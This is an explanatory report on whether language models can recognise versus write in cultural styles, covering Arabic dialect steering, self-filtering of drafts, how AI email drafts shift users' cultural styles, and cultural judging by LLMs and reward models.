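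### Steering Arabic dialects

The best evidence on steering how a model phrases things comes from Arabic. In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, researchers steered two models built for Arabic, ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B. They computed each steering vector from 2,000 to 12,000 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one in a dialect and one in standard Arabic. They added the vector while the model wrote the first 30 tokens of its reply.

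The table shows results for prompts that were already in the dialect. The percentages are dialect scores of the kind used in *AL-QASIDA*. Two people per dialect rated authenticity on a scale from 1 to 5. In the "dialect named" condition, the model was instructed to reply entirely in the natural, colloquial dialect (e.g. Egyptian) and not in standard Arabic.

| Model and dialect | Dialect score, no help | Dialect score, dialect named | Dialect score, steered | Authenticity, no help | Authenticity, steered |
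|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM, Egyptian | 30.6% | 63.1% | 51.2% | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| ALLaM, Moroccan | 16.8% | 51.8% | 31.0% | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| ALLaM, Saudi | 3.6% | 19.4% | 12.4% | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| ALLaM, Syrian | 9.4% | 26.0% | 15.6% | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Fanar, Egyptian | 1.8% | 38.3% | 38.4% | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Fanar, Moroccan | 2.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Fanar, Saudi | 0.4% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
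| Fanar, Syrian | 0.6% | 15.8% | 4.4% | 1.1 | 2.4 |

The average dialect score was 8% with no help, 24% with steering and 31% with the instruction. A single steering vector is far too small to hold the vocabulary of Egyptian Arabic, so the model must have already learned the words. ALLaM kept writing in the dialect even when the researchers steered only the first 10 to 20 tokens. Its main difficulty was evidently starting, as one would expect of a model that can write in a dialect but does not do so by default.

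Steering could even override the language of the prompt. When the prompt was in standard Arabic, steering gave ALLaM a dialect score of 29.3% for Moroccan and 21.5% for Egyptian. Steering had much less effect on Fanar, whose highest score was 10.2%.

Fanar's results for Saudi Arabic look different, because neither steering nor the instruction had much effect. The model may not know the dialect well. The Saudi steering vector came from only 2,000 sentence pairs, but that can't explain why the instruction also had little effect.

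Steering can also damage the writing. Fanar's Moroccan replies became more authentic, but human ratings fell from 3.9 to 2.2 for fluency and from 3.7 to 2.5 for coherence. Ratings by Gemini 2.5 Flash did not reflect this damage. Its average for fluency, coherence and authenticity rose from 2.9 to 4.1, while the human average fell from 3.0 to 2.7. The human raters did not score the replies to the instruction, so it is unclear whether they would have preferred those to the steered ones. Gemini rated steering above the instruction for all four dialects in Fanar but only for Egyptian in ALLaM.

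The researchers also tried amplifying individual units that were active mainly for one dialect. This raised ALLaM's score for Egyptian from 30.6% to 46.8% when the prompt was in Egyptian, but produced no dialect when the prompt was in standard Arabic. The output of these units covered only 5% to 21% of the full steering vector. The units that best distinguish a dialect are therefore not enough to make a model write in it, which somewhat supports the view that recognition and production differ. However, the full vector, which also came from comparing dialect with standard Arabic, did get the model to write in dialect.

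### Filtering a model's own drafts

If a model is better at recognising a style than at writing in it, it can write many drafts and keep only those it labels as being in that style. This needs no access to the model's activations and no new training.

C4STYLI's figures for Qwen2.5-32B show how much this might help. Wang and colleagues found that 48.9% of its Hong Kong slogans passed. When labelling real slogans, it recognised 75.1% of those from Hong Kong and 88.7% of those from the mainland, so it wrongly labelled 11.3% of the mainland ones as Hong Kong. Suppose that it writes 1,000 slogans and is equally good at labelling its own work:

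| | Drafts | Share kept | Drafts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Hong Kong style | 489 | 75.1% | 367 |
| Not in Hong Kong style | 511 | 11.3% | 58 |
| Total | 1,000 | 42.5% | 425 |

Of the 425 slogans the model keeps, 367 (86%) would be in the right style. It would need to write only about 2.4 drafts for each one it keeps. Real slogans pass the classifier about 90% of the time, so filtering would remove most of the gap for this model.

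This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and Wang and colleagues did not test filtering. The same calculation for other models shows that the best recogniser is not always the best filter:

| Model | Hong Kong slogans that passed | Expected share after filtering | Drafts needed per slogan kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49% | 86% | 2.4 |
| Gemma-3-27b | 70% | 95% | 2.4 |
| Gemma-3-4b | 63% | 79% | 1.8 |
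| SenseChat-5-Cantonese | 47% | 100% | 13 |

SenseChat-5-Cantonese failed to recognise most of the real Hong Kong slogans, but it never labelled a mainland slogan as a Hong Kong one. A filter can reject good drafts as long as it rarely accepts bad ones, so in theory the model would make a perfect filter for anyone willing to generate 13 drafts per slogan.

The 95% and 100% figures are higher than the rate at which real slogans pass. Either these models would keep only the most obvious Hong Kong slogans, or the calculated figures are too high.

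### Why filtering might work less well in practice

The calculation assumes that Qwen2.5-32B can reject a failed Hong Kong slogan as easily as a real mainland one, which is doubtful. The model wrote all these drafts in response to a request for Hong Kong style, so even the failures probably contain something it associates with Hong Kong. For example, if it put the city's name in a dull slogan because of that association, it may accept the slogan for the same reason.

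The result depends heavily on how often the model accepts its failed drafts. If it accepted 25% of them instead of 11.3%, the share of kept slogans in the right style would fall from 86% to 74%. At 50%, the share would be 59%. Filtering would not raise the share at all if the model accepted failures as often as successes.

Some evidence suggests that models can criticise their own attempts at a style. In Underwood and colleagues' study of historical writing, reasoning models usually preferred the authentic text to their own weak answer. But those models saw the two side by side, whereas a filter has to judge a draft without an authentic text for comparison.

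Filtering also changes the mix of slogans, even when the model already writes them in the right proportions. Suppose a model's slogans match the Hong Kong proportions in the earlier invented example, and a filter keeps each one with a probability equal to its chance of being from Hong Kong. Wordplay would rise from 50% of the slogans to 67%, and naming the city from 5% to 7%, while plain slogans would fall from 30% to 22% and formal ones from 15% to 4%. The classifier would label a larger share of the kept slogans as Hong Kong's, but the overall mix would be less like Hong Kong's. A stricter filter would exaggerate the style further, much as naming a culture in a prompt can make a model's answers more stereotyped.

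### What a test of filtering would show

Testing filtering properly would require readers from Hong Kong to compare the kept drafts with the rejected ones and with real slogans, without knowing which were which. They should also see the kept drafts together, to check whether the model repeats the same few devices.

If the readers clearly preferred the kept drafts, the model must have recognised something about the style that it did not reliably put into its writing. This would be evidence against the shallow view. It would fit only a weak form of the view that recognition and production are separate abilities, since the model also wrote every slogan the readers liked.

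If the classifier passed more of the kept drafts but the readers saw no improvement, the model and the classifier would probably be relying on the same surface cues. If the classifier scored the kept drafts no higher and the readers rated them no better, the model's success with real slogans would not extend to its own drafts. If the readers found the rejected drafts as convincing as both the kept ones and the real slogans, the main problem would be the classifier's low scores, not the model's writing.

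Successful filtering would not show whether the model could have written good slogans every time. To find out, researchers would need to compare the filtered slogans with first drafts the model wrote when steered or given a more detailed prompt. If readers liked those drafts just as much, the model could already write in the style and had only needed help to do so.

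## What recognition scores say about a model in use

Every writing prompt in the Hong Kong experiment named the target region, but people who use a model at work rarely name one. They click a button to draft an email, have the model mark answers, or ask it whether it knows a style. A high recognition score is useful evidence for some of these uses, but it is very weak evidence of how the model will write when the user has not mentioned culture.

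### Writing for people who have not asked for a style

In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time employees each wrote three emails to an imagined boss in their own language. One email asked for last-minute leave to attend a friend's wedding, one objected to a change in a project, and one turned down extra work. Participants wrote their first email without AI. For the other two, they could click a button to get an AI draft and edit it freely.

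Participants got either a direct draft or an indirect, apologetic one, and could not choose which. The direct request for leave described missing the wedding as "truly not an option for me". The indirect version contained five apologies, including one for "this selfish request".

The researchers translated the Japanese emails into English, and a bilingual coder counted markers of indirectness and politeness, such as hedges, apologies and polite forms of request. Without AI, the Japanese participants used significantly more of these markers than the Americans did. The table shows how the number of markers per 100 words changed when they used a draft:

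| Participants | With the direct draft | With the indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that a draft shifts a writer's style more when it clashes with the writer's culture. A simpler explanation is that people kept nearly all of the draft. On average, 87% to 95% of the words in the final emails came from it, so the emails ended up in the draft's style, and the change was larger when that style was further from the writer's own.

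The participants' own habits barely affected their assisted emails. In the study's regression, if one participant's unassisted email had one more marker per 100 words than another's, their assisted emails differed by only about 0.07 markers per 100 words. A single email is a rough measure of a person's habits, so the difference would have shrunk somewhat even without assistance.

Ordinary office software probably has a smaller effect. The researchers deliberately chose the most and least indirect drafts they could get from three models. Before translation, the direct drafts all came from English prompts and the indirect ones from Japanese prompts. A Japanese employee who writes the prompt in Japanese would therefore tend to get a more indirect draft. Across all 54 candidate drafts, those from Japanese prompts averaged 10.48 markers per 100 words, and those from English prompts 7.75. The analysis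 also excluded the 36% of Americans and 3% of Japanese who did not use both drafts.

Suggestions of a few words can also change how people write. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email a boss asking for two weeks' leave. Some wrote alone and others had autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o, whose instructions did not mention any culture.

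A classifier could tell the Indian texts from the American ones with 90.6% accuracy when people wrote alone and 83.5% when they had suggestions. The emails are better evidence about style because they involve fewer foods, names and festivals, and for them accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60.0%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55% of the time, so the classifier could hardly tell the assisted emails apart, though there were only 65 of them.

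The drop in accuracy does not show which group moved towards the other. About half the text in the assisted essays came from the same model, which would make any two groups more alike. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared each group's assisted essays with the other group's unassisted ones. Suggestions moved the Indian essays towards unassisted American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and the American essays towards unassisted Indian writing by 0.12. Both effects are small, but the Indian participants moved further. Their vocabulary also became more varied, which removed a difference between the two groups.

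In a preliminary check, GPT-4o made Indian suggestions once the text already had an Indian context. But the first food it suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. A test that named India in the prompt would have missed this problem.

Users may not correct a style that isn't theirs, because they may not notice it. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues had 81 people edit AI drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies. Editing made the drafts more like the participants' own writing, but the results were still closer to the model's style than to theirs. Yet the participants thought the edited texts represented their style just as well as texts they had written alone. The study covered personal style, but a shift in cultural style could be just as hard to notice.

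Professional writers may be more alert to it. In *Fabula*, Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026) consulted 42 writers, academics and other experts about a Google DeepMind app that plans and drafts stories. A professor of literature and creative writing with ties to India and the US said that American publishing expects "a little minimalism of language" compared with the South Asian market, and that South Asian stories tend to emphasise events while Western ones dwell more on characters' inner lives. A professor from Pakistan warned that one can't "just translate" the *Dastan-e-Amir Hamza*, a traditional cycle of adventure stories, into English. The app's story plans draw on Western writing manuals, so a South Asian writer who uses it gets some Western conventions without asking for them.

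These are opinions from interviews, not measurements of the app's output. But the writers who tried it reported related problems, even when they made explicit requests. A comedian and playwright from Kazakhstan and the UK wanted a sassy character like the older Central Asian women they knew, but the app kept making the character bland. When the same writer asked for a Muslim character, the app supplied a generic Muslim name and changed nothing else.

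The participants in the email and autocomplete experiments did not ask for a cultural style, so a benchmark that names the culture in every prompt does not test their situation. A suitable test would give people in different countries the same tool and compare their writing to what they would have written without it. A recognition score cannot replace that comparison, because a model can recognise a Japanese email perfectly and still offer American-style emails to every user.

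### Judging and filtering texts

A recognition score is much more relevant when the task is to sort real texts like those in the test. Even then, the results depend on the mix of texts. Suppose an archive contains 1,000 Chinese slogans, 50 from Hong Kong and 950 from the mainland. Qwen2.5-32B would find 38 of the 50 at the rates Wang and colleagues measured. It would also label about 107 mainland slogans as Hong Kong ones, so only about a quarter of the slogans it labelled as Hong Kong ones would be correct.

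Developers also use language models to mark other models' writing, and a model that scores well on recognition may do this poorly. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest on the multiple-choice questions, so a developer choosing a judge by recognition score would have chosen it. The researchers had it mark the other seven models' open answers from 0 to 2, and compared its marks with a native-speaking linguist's on 1,238 answers.

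They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 0 means two markers agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly.

| Quality | Weighted kappa | Linguist's average mark | Gemini's average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.833 | 1.494 | 1.580 |
| Suitability for the situation | 0.261 | 0.767 | 1.560 |
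| Cultural accuracy | 0.112 | 0.054 | 0.574 |
| Cultural richness | 0.100 | 0.054 | 0.510 |

Gemini judged language well but was far more lenient than the linguist about culture. The two gave the same mark for accuracy 59.8% of the time. The linguist gave at least 94% of the answers zero, so a judge that gave every answer zero would have agreed with the linguist much more often.

Some of the disagreement may come from the linguist's strictness, and kappa also tends to be low when one rater gives almost everything the same score. Even so, Gemini could not replace this linguist, since it gave GPT-OSS 120B an average accuracy score of 1.113 while the linguist gave it 0.074.

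A judge's mistakes do more damage when developers use it as a reward model, which means they train another model to score highly with it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested what reward models respond to, using 100 examples each from Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture. They changed the central cultural idea in an answer but kept the culture's name, which should affect the score a lot. They also tried removing the name, changing the language or rephrasing the answer, which should affect the score much less. The best reward models behaved as they should, but the weaker ones responded more to the superficial changes.

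If a writer and a judge rely on the same surface cue, such as a city's name, training rewards the writer for overusing it, and the score rises as the writing becomes a caricature.

This can happen even if the judge's probabilities are exactly right. In the earlier invented example, suppose a developer keeps each slogan with a probability equal to its chance of being from Hong Kong, retrains the writer on the kept slogans, and does this five times. The developer would see the average score rise steadily from 68% to 90%, but plain slogans, which are common in Hong Kong, would fall from 30% of the output to about 3%.

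Recognition scores can still help developers choose a reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 8B model with each of 17 reward models. Reward models that were better at picking the best of four answers tended to produce models that did better on three cultural tests, and this accuracy accounted for more than 60% of the variation in results. However, GPT-4o marked two of the three tests, so some of the improvement may reflect what language models tend to score highly. The tests also focused on knowledge more than style.

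Developers could adapt the test of superficial changes to style by adding the words "Hong Kong" to a mainland slogan and removing them from a Hong Kong one. If either change greatly affected the judge's score, the judge would be a poor choice for training a writer.

### A model's description of its own ability

A user might ask a model whether it knows how Hong Kong advertisers write. Wang and colleagues found that models often described Hong Kong slogans as interactive, playful and full of wordplay. But the models misjudged real examples of Hong Kong humour, and the slogans DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote lacked that humour.

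A correct description is therefore not evidence that a model can write in the style. It may not even be evidence that the model already knew the style, because the recognition prompt had described it. The description is also too general to help a writer much. Advertising in London is often playful and full of wordplay too, and a London copywriter who knew only this about Hong Kong advertising could not write a convincing Hong Kong slogan.

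### What each kind of evidence supports

The table lists some claims that people might want to make about a model and the evidence that would support them:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model describes the style correctly | It can give a general account of the style | Whether it can recognise or write the style |
| The model labels real texts correctly | It can sort similar texts | Whether it relies on surface cues, and how it writes |
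| It still does so without those cues, on texts that local readers can also place | It recognises something deeper about the style | How it writes |
| A classifier passes its writing when the prompt names the culture | It can produce features that the classifier links to the culture | Whether local readers would accept the writing |
| Members of the culture find its texts as convincing as real ones, without knowing which are which | It can write in the style on request, in that genre | What it writes when nobody names the culture |
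| People write differently with the tool than without it | The tool changes its users' style | Whether they mind, and whether the change lasts |

Blind judgement by members of a culture is the best evidence that a model has successfully produced that culture's style. One of the experts in the Fabula project, a social scientist from Mexico and the UK, said that evaluation should be done by "someone from the culture itself". To find out how the model writes by default, the judges would need to see texts from prompts that did not name the culture.

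### When a model should not adapt

A model that can write convincingly in a culture's style should not necessarily do so whenever it guesses that a user belongs to that culture. Miao and colleagues warn that adapting to a user's culture can reinforce stereotypes, override what the user intended, and fail people who belong to more than one culture. They studied units of measurement partly because units are relatively safe to adapt, but they still had to leave the UK out of their questions about distance and room size because people there use both metric and imperial units.

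Nationality is a poor guide to which email draft a person will find more natural. Sakai and colleagues asked participants which draft had felt more natural, and 49% of the Japanese participants chose the indirect one while 19% chose the direct one. Among the Americans, 30% chose the direct draft, 22% chose the indirect one, and 40% found both equally natural. A tool that gave the indirect draft to Japanese users and the direct draft to Americans would have given about a fifth of each group the one they found less natural.

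The same is true of content. Of the 24 Indians who wrote without AI in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, three chose Christmas as their favourite festival and 11 chose a public figure from outside India. A tool that suggested Diwali and a Bollywood star to all of them would have suited some of them badly, though in a different way from one that suggested Christmas to everyone.

The right style also depends on the reader. The professor with ties to India and the US pointed out that a writer of South Asian origin may be writing for South Asians who read English, or for Americans or Europeans. A model can't identify the intended readers from the writer's origin alone. Imitating a group's speech can also offend. A South African screenwriter told the Fabula researchers about hesitating to write in some local slang for this reason, and Sakai and colleagues note that users may see automatic adaptation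 as mimicry.

A plain default style is therefore sometimes defensible, especially when the model knows little about the user and the user can easily change the result. But no default is completely neutral. GPT-5.5's drafts averaged 7.33 markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 10.27. A bad default also harms some users more than others. Sakai and colleagues suggest that an email with too little deference could seriously offend a Japanese boss, while too much would do an American employee little harm.

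A model can reasonably choose units based on strong clues about the user's country, because the convention is usually clear and mistakes are easy to spot. For an email to a boss, it would be better to offer a direct and an indirect draft, or to learn from the user's past emails, which are better evidence of how they want to sound than their nationality is.
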